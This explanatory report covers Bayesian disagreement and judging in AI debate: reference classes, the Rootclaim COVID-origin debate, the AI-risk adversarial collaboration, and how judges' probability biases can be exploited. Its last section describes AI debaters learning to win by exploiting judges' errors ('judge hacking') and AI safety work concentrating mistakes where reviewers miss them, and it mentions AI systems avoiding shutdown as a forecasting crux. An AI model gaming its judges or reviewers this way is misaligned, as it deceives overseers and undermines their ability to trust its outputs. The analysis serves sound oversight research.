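In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result about when opinions converge. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state it for two people who see the same growing stream of evidence. If Alice gives zero probability to every event to which Bob gives zero probability, then she gives probability 1 to their opinions becoming arbitrarily close. When the condition holds in both directions, Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging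 of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe it as agreement about which events are possible.

The theorem also needs the evidence to be *complete*, which means that it eventually settles every question of interest. Studies of a drug may not do that. Go back to the dispute in which Alice and Bob share the 20% prior and the 60% for working drugs, but put the rate for useless drugs at 20% and 55%. Now suppose 200 studies come in and exactly half are favourable. For each pair of one favourable and one unfavourable study:

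- Alice multiplies her odds by (0.60/0.20) × (0.40/0.80) = 1.5
- Bob multiplies his by (0.60/0.55) × (0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.97

Alice and Bob began with the same probability that the drug works and saw the same studies. After a hundred pairs, Alice is practically certain that it works, and Bob gives it a 1% chance.

Neither of them expected a rate of 50%, so both should suspect that something is wrong with their figures. If they had allowed for other rates from the start, both would learn from the studies that this drug gets favourable results about half the time. But they could still disagree about whether a 50% rate is typical of working drugs or of useless ones, and more studies of the same drug wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

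Nielsen and Stewart show that cases like this can arise without anyone being irrational. In one example, two polling experts give a party a 42% and a 58% chance of winning an election. After both learn who won the primaries, their estimates move to 33% and 67%, because the party has nominated a candidate whom the first expert considers the weakest in the field and the second considers the strongest. In general, evidence pushes two people further apart when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person who already finds the claim less probable and above 1 for the other. Nielsen and Stewart also prove that, under a weaker assumption than Blackwell and Dubins's, a rational person may have to expect that endless shared evidence will lead either to consensus or to polarization, without being sure which. They object that Blackwell and Dubins's assumption "just assumes a great deal of agreement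 out of the gate".

A debate ends after a limited number of turns. Even when the theorem applies, it covers only the long run and doesn't determine how close two people's views will be after thirty studies.

### The reference class problem

When a prior such as Alice's 20% comes from a base rate, it depends on the *reference class*, the group of similar cases used to calculate that rate. Alice's drug belongs to many groups, including all drugs that reach this stage of testing, drugs for the same disease, and drugs from the same company. If these groups have different success rates, which rate should be used as the prior?

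The philosopher Alan Hájek defines the *reference class problem* as the problem that arises when one wants the probability of a single claim but can classify the case in several ways, and the probability changes with the classification. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), he argues that it affects all the main accounts of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that a drug has one probability of working given that it is a heart drug and another given that it comes from a small company. This removes the apparent contradiction between the figures, but someone deciding whether to take the drug still needs to know which probability to use.

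An American court faced this problem in the 1990s. Officers at Kennedy Airport in New York arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing a total of 427.4 grams of heroin. The court found that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the amount he had carried on all eight trips, but nobody knew how much he had carried on the first seven.

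The trial judge first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. After an appeals court rejected that estimate, the prosecution produced records of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport during the period of Shonubi's trips. From these, a government expert calculated a 99% chance that Shonubi had carried a total of at least 2,090 grams on his seven earlier trips. The judge sentenced him to 151 months again. The appeals court overturned this sentence because it wanted evidence about Shonubi specifically, and he was finally sentenced to 97 months based only on the 427.4 grams.

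Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson questioned the choice of reference class in the case in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001). Shonubi belonged to the class of Nigerian smugglers caught at Kennedy Airport, but he also belonged to the class of smugglers of all nationalities and, because of his job, to the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge. Toll collectors presumably carry almost no heroin on an average flight. Nobody disputed that he belonged to all these classes, so checking the facts couldn't settle which one to use.

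One reason to choose the narrowest class is that it takes the most information about the case into account. But the narrowest class of all contains only Shonubi, and the records don't show what he carried. Two narrow classes can also support opposite predictions. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, so we can't predict from either class alone whether Nixon was a pacifist.

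### Choosing a class by statistics

Cheng (2009) argues that courts can solve the problem in practice by treating the choice of a class as *model selection*, the statistical problem of choosing between simpler and more complicated descriptions of the same data. A class that is too broad ignores differences that matter. A class that is too narrow has so few members that its base rate is mostly chance. One of the standard tools for balancing these errors is Akaike's information criterion, or AIC:

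AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where *k* is the number of rates the model estimates and *L* is the probability that it gives to the data. The model with the lowest AIC wins.

Suppose Alice's drug has a known biological mechanism and comes from a large company. She and Bob have records of 100 earlier drugs, of which 20 worked. Of the 40 with a known mechanism, 12 worked, compared with 8 of the other 60. Among those 40, 7 of the 20 from large companies worked, and 5 of the 20 from small ones.

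| How to group the 100 drugs | Rates estimated | ln L | AIC | Prior for Alice's drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | −50.0 | 102.1 | 20% |
| By known mechanism | 2 | −48.0 | 100.0 | 30% |
| By mechanism, then by company size for the forty | 3 | −47.8 | 101.5 | 35% |

AIC selects the middle row. The success rates of drugs with and without a known mechanism differ enough to justify separating them, but the difference between large and small companies could easily be due to chance. A judge can check every step of this calculation, so debaters can't simply pick whichever class suits them.

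This example also shows the method's limits. Another widely used criterion, the Bayesian information criterion, replaces 2k with k ln n, where *n* is the number of cases. Its penalty for each rate is about 4.6 instead of 2, so it selects the first row. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, a prior of 30% gives a 56% chance that the drug works, and a prior of 20% gives 43%. The verdict then depends on which criterion the judge accepts. Both are defensible, since they serve somewhat different purposes.

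The calculation is also limited to the groupings that somebody has proposed and the records that exist. In Shonubi's case, it could have shown whether smugglers' nationality helps to predict how much they carry, but not whether the smugglers that officers catch carry more than those who get through, because the records covered only people who had been caught. And if very few earlier cases share both of two relevant features, like Nixon's, the data will provide little evidence about the combination.

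Cheng's approach works better for a large number of cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish the problem of finding the probability of a single event from that of making many such predictions together. They argue that statistical tools can't solve the first problem but can efficiently reduce the second. Suppose Alice's reference classes give each of a thousand drugs a 30% chance of working, and Bob's give each a 10% chance. The result for a single drug wouldn't show that either of them is wrong. But if researchers later find out which of the thousand work, the share can't be close to both 30% and 10%, so the results will show that at least one of them is wrong.

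For AI debate, this suggests that developers could train debaters to choose good reference classes in fields with plenty of resolved cases. It helps less with one-off questions, where people may not even agree on what counts as a similar case.

### An attempt to close a large gap

The Forecasting Research Institute studied one such question in a project on the risk that AI poses to humanity. The project used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 and followed up on a 2022 tournament that had revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters.

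According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the 22 participants formed two camps. The concerned camp, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical camp, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The odds differ by a factor of about 200.

The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But neither camp moved much towards the other during the project, and even one of the top cruxes was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about 1 percentage point.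 The institute's replication data include each participant's forecasts conditional on each crux.

There is a mathematical reason why good cruxes are hard to find. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If both camps give a crux the same probability, today's gap between them is the average of the gaps they expect afterwards, so neither can expect it to shrink. Only a crux to which they give different probabilities can be expected to narrow the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concerned camp gives some event a 40% chance, and would put the risk at 35% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The sceptics give the event a 1% chance, and would put the risk at 3% if it happens and 0.09% if it doesn't. The gap would grow from 20 points to 32 if the event happens and shrink to 10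 if it doesn't. The sceptics therefore expect the gap to halve, while the concerned camp expects it to average 19 points.

The camps were closer when asked about a longer period and a broader range of outcomes. They gave median probabilities of 40% and 30% that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Part of the dispute therefore seems to have been about how soon such outcomes would happen.

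The result fits the view that the camps had different priors, since weeks of discussing the same arguments didn't resolve their disagreement. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives a similar explanation for the 2022 tournament. It attributes the deadlock to differences in how much weight people gave to base rates for technological catastrophes versus the unique features of AI, which is a dispute about reference classes. But 22 people chosen because they disagreed are a small and unusual sample. They also had no judge, and their forecasts date from before most of the recent progress in AI.

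The You On AI Field Guide reports that by September 2025 both groups in the tournament had greatly underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that AI systems achieved. This is a reason to trust both groups less on the speed of progress. It is weaker evidence about which group was right about catastrophe, because people can agree on how fast AI improves and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

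### What a judge can do

A judge who can't decide between two priors can ask how much the choice matters. Suppose the judge will accept a claim if its probability is above some threshold *t*. The prior at which the verdict changes is

prior = t / [t + (1 − t) × likelihood ratio]

With a likelihood ratio of 10, the prior must be at least 1/11, or about 9%, to reach a threshold of 50%. Alice and Bob then only have to agree on whether more than 9% of drugs like this one work, not on an exact prior. If the judge needs to be 95% sure, the prior must be at least 66%, and the drug fails on both Alice's prior and Bob's.

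For the thirty studies, whether the prior is worth debating depends on whose figures the debaters use. On Alice's figures, with a Bayes factor of 3.4 million, the verdict changes only if the prior is below one in 3.4 million. Hardly anybody would defend a prior that low, so the debaters needn't discuss the prior. On Bob's figures, the verdict changes at a prior of about 36%, so a debate about priors could matter.

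The judge can also give a *conditional verdict*, which states what follows from each assumption without choosing between them. The table shows the probability that the drug works after the thirty studies, for various priors and various rates at which useless drugs get favourable results:

| Prior | Rate of 20% | Rate of 40% | Rate of 50% | Rate of 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% | 75% | 18% | 8% |
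| 20% | over 99% | 94% | 51% | 30% |
| 40% | over 99% | 97% | 73% | 54% |

Debate is well suited to producing such a table. Each entry follows from its assumptions by arithmetic, and if Alice gets one wrong, Bob can point to it. The reader can also see that the prior makes little practical difference at a rate of 20% but determines the verdict at 50% or 55%.

The drawback is that a patient who has to decide whether to take the drug still doesn't have an answer. The table also grows quickly. Ten disputed assumptions with three plausible values each produce 59,049 combinations. Debaters would have to argue about which assumptions to include, and a debater who expects to lose could keep adding doubtful assumptions until the verdict was useless.

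The remaining option is to debate the choice of reference class as a separate claim, such as "drugs with a known mechanism are a better guide to this drug than drugs in general". Parts of this are leaf claims that the judge can look up, such as whether the drug has a known mechanism, how many earlier drugs had one, and how many of those worked. If a debater leaves out unfavourable cases, the opponent may produce them. If there are enough cases, the judge can also use Cheng's method to check whether the distinction improves predictions.

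But Bob can reply that the earlier drugs treated other diseases, or that companies have since become better at finding mechanisms for ineffective drugs. Whether these differences matter depends on what is typical in another class of cases. Each round of this argument narrows the class and leaves fewer records to use as evidence.

This regress ends harmlessly if the debaters reach a set of records that both accept as relevant, or find that every class still in dispute gives a prior that leads to the same verdict. Otherwise they run out of comparable cases and are left with a judgment about how similar two things are or how plausible a mechanism sounds. The judge could then supply a prior, as people do in imitative generalization, and have the debaters argue from it. The verdict would be only as good as that prior, so the judge should state the number to let anyone with a different prior redo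 the calculation.

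## A human example: the Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19

In a debate decided in early 2024, two people argued about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 reached people from an infected animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first cases. Each put numbers on the evidence and staked $100,000 on the verdict of two judges. No AI system took part, but the debate left an unusually detailed record of how much weight each person gave the evidence on a real inductive question.

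### The challenge and the verdict

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to disputed questions. He offers to bet $100,000 against anyone who disagrees with its conclusions. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) starts from odds of about 110 to 1 in favour of an animal origin over the escape of an engineered virus. It then adjusts these odds by nine factors, seven of which favour an escape. The largest factor is 20, for the outbreak beginning in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a major coronavirus laboratory. Together the factors multiply to 3,200, which turns the odds into 28 to 1 in favour of an escape. After allowing for two other hypotheses, Rootclaim puts the probability of an escape at 89%.

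Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, accepted the bet. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes three video sessions, about fifteen hours in all, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides presented their arguments and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place in the session on genes.

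The debaters chose the two judges together. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a Stanford PhD who has studied bacteria and the immune system. Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with a PhD from MIT who has modelled viruses. Each judge ruled separately and could declare a draw. Both ruled for Miller, who had argued for an animal origin.

### Three items of evidence

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and held the stakes for a fee of $1,000, later put six people's estimates into one table. The six were the debaters, the judges, Alexander and Daniel Filan, who had interviewed Barnes about AI debate. They structured their calculations differently, so the individual entries are approximate. The figures for the furin cleavage site, a feature of the virus's genes, combine three of Alexander's entries.

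| | First known cases at the market | Furin cleavage site | Chance that the lab had a suitable virus | Final odds, all items included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 4,000 to 1 for animals | 200 to 1 for animals | 0.1% | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for animals |
| Wilf | 2 to 1 for animals | 25 to 1 for the lab | 50% | 530 to 1 for the lab |
| Stansifer | 2,000 to 1 for animals | 20 to 1 for the lab | 50% | 1,300 to 1 for animals |
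| Van Treuren | 1,000 to 1 for animals | 4 to 1 for the lab | 1% | 290 to 1 for animals |
| Alexander | 500 to 1 for animals | 25 to 1 for the lab | 50% | 17 to 1 for animals |
| Filan | 330 to 1 for animals | 24 to 1 for the lab | 16% | 25 to 1 for animals |

The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, where some stalls sold live wild animals. Wilf and Miller disagreed about some of the facts of the early cases. Wilf pointed to a patient with no link to the market who seemed to have fallen ill on December 8, three days before the vendor. Miller replied that the man had been in hospital for dental treatment that day and caught COVID there later. Wilf also argued that doctors found so many market cases because they were looking for them. Miller answered that the authorities began looking specifically for links to the market on December 30, after the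 earliest cases.

The larger disagreement was about the reference class. Miller estimated that, after a leak, the chance that the first known case would be a vendor at this market was 1 in 10,000, because about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked there. Wilf thought the right comparison was with other seafood markets, which are crowded, wet and badly ventilated. When China had almost no COVID, he said, about half of its new outbreaks began in such markets, including one in Beijing that sold no wild animals. Miller replied that infected frozen goods had caused those outbreaks. In the Beijing case, according to a report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, investigators found a matching virus on salmon from sealed packages. Wilf answered that frozen goods didn't explain why the outbreaks began in markets and not in the other places that receive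 them, so a judge could accept the salmon result and still not know which comparison to use.

A likelihood ratio also needs the probability of the same evidence if the virus came from an animal. Miller put it at 40%, because 7 of the 17 Wuhan shops known to sell wildlife were at this market. Dividing 40% by 1 in 10,000 gives his 4,000. Wilf put the probability below 10% and later below 3%, arguing that the first SARS virus had mostly infected food handlers in restaurants and elsewhere. He accused his critics of treating the 1 in 10,000 as if it were the whole ratio.

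The ratio for the market accounts for most of the disagreement about the verdict. In *COVID origins debate*, his reply to Alexander, Wilf (2024) points out that Alexander's figures would make a laboratory leak 94% probable if the market ratio were weak. If Wilf's market ratio of 2 to 1 replaces those of Filan and the two judges, Filan's total becomes about 7 to 1 for the laboratory and van Treuren's becomes nearly 2 to 1 for the laboratory. Stansifer's total still favours animals, but only by 1.3 to 1. Conversely, Stansifer's market ratio would change Wilf's total from 530 to 1 for the laboratory to about 2 to 1 for animals.

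People agreed more about the *furin cleavage site*, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that a human enzyme cuts, which helps the virus enter cells. The virus has twelve extra genetic letters there, and none of its known close relatives has such a site. Two years before the pandemic, the Wuhan laboratory and American colleagues had proposed adding furin cleavage sites to bat viruses. The funder rejected their grant proposal, but Deigin argued that the laboratory could have done the work anyway. All six people counted the insertion as evidence for a laboratory origin, by factors of 5 to 50.

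Miller argued that the details of the site were evidence against a laboratory origin. No engineer had used its sequence before, and virologists would have expected it to work badly. The insertion also cut across the existing three-letter units of the genetic code, which would have been a pointless complication for an engineer. Miller counted these oddities as 2,000 to 1 against a laboratory origin, van Treuren as about 60 to 1, and Wilf and Alexander as 4 to 1. Stansifer gave them no separate weight.

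Part of this spread comes from dependence between the oddities. Suppose engineers had a 1 in 10 chance of choosing one strange feature and a 1 in 20 chance of choosing another. Multiplying gives a 1 in 200 chance of both, but Alexander objected that scientists who make one strange choice may be more likely to make the other. Deigin suggested that the engineers might have imitated nature on purpose. If there was a 10% chance of that, and the site would then look just as it would in a natural virus, all the oddities together could favour an animal origin by at most 10 to 1, however many Miller listed.

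The estimates for the starting virus are closer to a dispute about priors. To engineer the COVID virus, the laboratory would have needed a very similar one, and none appeared in its published lists of viruses. Miller took this as good evidence that the laboratory didn't have one, since it had no reason to hide such a virus before the pandemic. Deigin replied that researchers often have a backlog of unpublished samples. Nobody could check the laboratory's samples, so the judges had to rely on their general knowledge of laboratories. Van Treuren had worked in four microbiology laboratories and was practically certain that this one had unpublished samples, but he gave only a 1% chance that one was close enough. According to Miller, Stansifer later said his own estimate of 50% was too high, but that he hadn't needed a lower figure to reach his conclusion.

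The judges' totals differ by less than a factor of five, but they disagreed more on individual considerations. Stansifer, for example, counted the need for a successful cover-up as 10 to 1 against a leak, while van Treuren gave it no weight. Van Treuren instead counted the lack of early outbreaks in other cities as 10 to 1 in favour of a leak.

### How the totals became extreme

During the debate, Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 in favour of a leak, to show what the calculation gave with no allowance for human error. Miller responded with a slide that multiplied about twenty steps into odds of 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 against a leak. Twenty ratios averaging 19 to 1 are enough to produce that number. Alexander at first criticised Miller for the slide, then apologised in his follow-up because he had become convinced that Miller was only mocking Rootclaim's method.

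Wilf's remedy is to limit each ratio by the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Miller's reasoning about the market is wrong, and that in that case a leak would have had a 1 in 50 chance of first appearing there. These numbers are invented, but they show how strong the effect is:

0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/50 ≈ 1/900

A small doubt about the argument has made the evidence roughly eleven times weaker. Wilf applied this kind of correction to his own side. He said he could have argued for odds of a million to 1 on the furin cleavage site, but claimed only 20 to 1.

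Alexander's estimate for the market began at 10,000 to 1. He divided it by four because animals could also have infected people elsewhere in Wuhan, and then by five, mainly because Wilf disagreed so strongly, which left 500 to 1. The second correction is hard for a judge to check, since there is no obvious reason to divide by five rather than two or fifty.

One can also correct too much. Astral Codex Ten uses the example of a hundred ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, from an asteroid to a prank by aliens. Someone who modestly gives each a 1% chance, and treats them as independent, ends up only 37% sure that the sun will rise.

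Wilf had another reason to distrust large ratios. If the market evidence favours an animal origin by 10,000 to 1 and the furin cleavage site favours a laboratory origin by 10,000 to 1, a very improbable coincidence has happened whichever side is right. He thought a mistake in the analysis was more likely. Alexander accepted this in part and lowered some of his figures, but noted that a virus has many features, and a 1-in-50 coincidence should turn up about once among fifty of them.

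Even after such corrections, the six totals cover 23 orders of magnitude, mostly because of Miller's deliberately extreme figures. Among the four people who weren't debating, the highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of nearly 80, enough to turn a 90% probability into about 10%. These four still reached the same verdict because their totals were all far from even odds. Their stated confidence also deserves some caution. The judges' totals correspond to probabilities above 99%, but a group of superforecasters who studied the question at around the same time gave an animal origin 75%.

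### What the participants concluded about the method

Wilf respected the judges but thought they had reached the wrong answer. His main complaint in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024) is that the judges combined his cautious ratios with Miller's extreme ones. If one debater allows for error and the other doesn't, averaging their figures will favour the one who doesn't. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had raised its own probability of a leak.

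The judges denied that their verdicts depended on the calculations. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before adding a calculation, and doubted that calculating was an appropriate way to estimate the answer. Van Treuren did both informal reasoning and the calculation, and was relieved when they agreed. He thought numbers "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because choosing the evidence and assigning values to it still require intuitive judgments. Wilf may therefore be right about the calculations, but that would not necessarily explain the verdicts.

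He also thought Miller's skill had influenced the result. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost every objection. In his closing argument, Wilf conceded that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world, but said the judges should care more about the overall inference than about who won each dispute over a detail. For future debates, he wanted written arguments and more chances to hear what the judges were thinking and correct their mistakes early. Astral Codex Ten supports both changes but doubts they would have changed this verdict, because Wilf never made clear what the overall inference was and much of his evidence failed under questioning.

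Miller cared less about probabilistic analysis. He saw the debate as an experiment in getting paid to refute a false theory, and he thought its value was that more people learned the theory was wrong. He declined a rematch.

Alexander went from about 50% to 90% confident in an animal origin, but concluded that Rootclaim's method doesn't work, because there is too much evidence and nobody knows how to quantify it reliably. His own first calculation had given 99.999%, which he had planned to ignore. He suggested that Wilf train five people in the method to see whether they independently reach similar answers. Rootclaim replied that this wouldn't convince a wide audience, though it had no better idea. The test would measure consistency between analysts, not accuracy, but without it a judge has little reason to prefer one trained analyst's ratios to another's.

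### What the judges needed

Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate itself took 15 hours, and the judges spent the rest checking the debaters' claims and writing their decisions. The two debaters had already gathered and organised the evidence, but this did not save the judges most of the work.

The judges had to follow and combine arguments about viral genetics, the spread of an epidemic and laboratory practice. Their own experience mattered at several points. Van Treuren knew from writing grant applications that scientists often begin the work before they apply, so he gave little weight to the rejection of the laboratory's proposal. He also asked the debaters about standard statistical methods for estimating how many viruses remain undiscovered, and thought it would have helped if they had had more specialist knowledge. Yet he described himself as unskilled in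 Bayesian analysis and was sure he had made significant mistakes.

He was reluctant to go beyond what the debaters had presented. He thought about 1% was closer to a realistic estimate of the annual chance that such a laboratory leaks, but he used 5%, partly because Miller's side had offered little evidence on this. His number therefore reflected how well the debaters had argued as well as what he believed.

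Finding suitable judges can also take a long time. Wilf had accepted a similar challenge about vaccines, and a year later the two sides were still arguing over who should judge it.

### Later evidence

The origin of the virus remains unresolved. The encyclopedia article *COVID-19 lab leak theory* still described the original source of transmission as unclear in 2026. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, quotes the former White House official Ashish Jha as now considering a leak more likely, which is a change of opinion, not a new finding. The virologist Angela Rasmussen still argues against a leak in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*.

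Some later work challenges evidence that Miller used. Econ Journal Watch's *Michael Weissman on Lab Leak and Science* describes an error in a 2022 paper that concluded the virus probably entered humans twice. According to Weissman, correcting the error makes a single introduction more likely. Neither judge gave this evidence any weight in his calculation, so the correction wouldn't change their totals. A newer critique by Weissman (2026), who considers a laboratory origin much more probable, disputes the case for the market by arguing that the virus was already fairly widespread before any known market-linked case. If he is right, the largest ratio in both judges' calculations would have to be much smaller.

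## How debaters can exploit a judge's errors about probability

Van Treuren was sure he had made mistakes in his probability calculation for the Rootclaim debate. Psychologists have studied such mistakes since the 1970s and found that many are systematic, meaning most people err in the same direction on the same kind of problem. A debater can exploit a systematic error without saying anything false.

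An AI debater doesn't need to know any psychology to exploit a judge's errors about probability. Training rewards whichever arguments win, so a debater can learn to make arguments that work because the judge misjudges them, which is a form of judge hacking. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, their mistakes would be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

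### Neglecting the base rate

*Base-rate neglect* means giving too little weight to how common something is when there is also specific evidence about the case. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe a study of doctors who learned that a test is positive for 90% of patients with a tumour. Most concluded that a patient with a positive result has a 90% chance of having a tumour. If only 1% of patients have one, and the test is also positive for 10% of healthy patients, the chance is actually about 8%.

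Thompson and Schumann had met an experienced prosecutor who reasoned in a similar way. If the culprit and the defendant share a blood type found in 10% of the population, he said, the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. They named this the *prosecutor's fallacy*:

P(guilty | match) = 1 − P(match | innocent)

The formula is wrong because it leaves out the prior. If the other evidence makes guilt 20% probable, Bayes' rule gives 71% after the match.

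A defence attorney had made the opposite mistake, known as the *defence attorney's fallacy*. If 1% of people have the culprit's blood type, then 10,000 people in a city of a million have it, so the defendant's match supposedly proves almost nothing. This overlooks the fact that hardly any of those 10,000 people are suspects.

To see how common the two fallacies are, Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a description of a robbery by a man in a ski mask. The students first estimated the probability that a suspect was guilty, and on average they said 25%. They then read that the suspect's hair matched a hair in the mask. Half were told that the chance of a match was 2% if the suspect was innocent. The other half were told that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

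| | "2% chance if innocent" | "2% of people, or 20,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers fitting the prosecutor's fallacy | 22% | 4% |
| Answers fitting the defence attorney's fallacy | 8% | 17% |
| Average final probability of guilt | 72% | 53% |

Both descriptions were accurate, but the choice between them changed the average estimate by 19 percentage points. The difference in the second row could be due to chance. When Thompson and Schumann applied Bayes' rule to each student's own first estimate, the average came to 93%. So the students' main error was giving the match too little weight, which someone who worries only about judges overrating statistical evidence would miss.

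People don't always neglect base rates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 294 people judged whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor. They accurately combined their priors with the evidence.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that much of the error comes from how researchers present the numbers. People do better with *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases. In the invented drug example, 20 out of 100 drugs work, and 12 of those 20 get a favourable result in their first study. So do 16 of the 80 that don't work. That means 12 of the 28 drugs with a favourable result work, which is the 43% Bayes' rule gave earlier. *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that this format reduces base-rate neglect in both people and language models. Part of the reason may be that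 it leaves less arithmetic to do.

Current AI models do this arithmetic well. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave nearly perfect answers to problems with explicit base rates and error rates. Small models had more trouble when the same kind of information was in a story. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30.

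A strong model is therefore unlikely to mishandle a base rate it is given. But in a debate, Alice could tell the judge that working drugs usually produce results like these, and leave out how few drugs work and how often useless ones produce the same results. The judge would then have to notice that both numbers are missing.

### Anchoring on the first number

*Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%, as Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Researchers have since found anchoring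 in courtroom sentencing, negotiations and property valuation. It persists even when people are experts, know about the effect or have money at stake.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether an earlier score affects the grades that eight language models give texts on a scale from 0 to 5. For some gradings, they added a note with a score supposedly from an earlier review. They had drawn this score at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its grades by 0.7 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The models couldn't know that the score was random, and it may be sensible to give an earlier review some weight.

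The effect is harder to justify in cases with known answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 messages that another classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of them when it could not see the wrong label and 11% when it could. They also showed GPT-4.1 wrong labels for messages it could label correctly, and it switched to the wrong label in 10% of cases.

Jhang's newer models seem more resistant. He asked them for quantities such as physical measurements or dates, after first asking whether the answer was above or below a number from a random generator. He measured the effect with an index:

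index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The index is 0 if the model ignores the anchor and 1 if its estimate moves in proportion to the anchor. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, so it practically adopted the random number. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had low scores. But GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers, and a model that knows an answer has no reason to rely on the anchor. Nobody knows how often useless drugs get favourable results, so the judge in Alice and Bob's dispute can't resist an anchor by already knowing the answer.

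A small change in that number would greatly change the judge's conclusion, because the judge uses it thirty times, once for each study. Suppose the judge would have settled on 50% without hearing from either debater. With a 20% prior that the drug works and twenty favourable studies out of thirty, the judge would then put the chance that it works at 51%. If Alice speaks first and her figure of 20% lowers the judge's estimate from 50% to 45%, the judge would instead put that chance at 77%.

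Threshold questions, such as "Is the probability at least 65%?", can also anchor the judge. Experimenters create anchors with questions of exactly this form, so whoever chooses the 65% may be influencing the answer.

### Details that make a story sound likelier

The *conjunction fallacy* is judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to fit the stereotype of a feminist. People thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

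The error is also common outside puzzles about Linda. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) analysed estimates that 553 Americans made shortly before the 2020 presidential election, such as the chance that Biden would win both Ohio and Missouri. In 58.5% of judgments about such combinations, people rated the combination as more likely than at least one of its parts, and in more than a third of those cases they rated it as more likely than both. GPT-5 answered the same questions while playing people of the same age, sex, education and state. It made the error in 18.8% of its judgments and almost never rated a combination as more likely than both parts.

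Psychologists disagree about why people sometimes judge a detailed event more probable than a simpler one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman thought people judge probability by how well a description fits their mental picture, and details improve the fit. On another account, people's underlying probabilities are consistent but their answers contain random noise, with more noise for complicated events. The cause matters because a debater can exploit a preference for vivid detail much more reliably than random noise.

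Some newer models almost never make the error on standard tests. On the English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never made it, while Mistral Large made it 10% of the time. But these tests may overstate how well a model reasons, because the Linda problem probably appears many times in its training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes tests of Jev, a model that answers questions with probabilities. Jev was right all 500 times on the original task, but wrong all 500 times on an edited version with the same logic.

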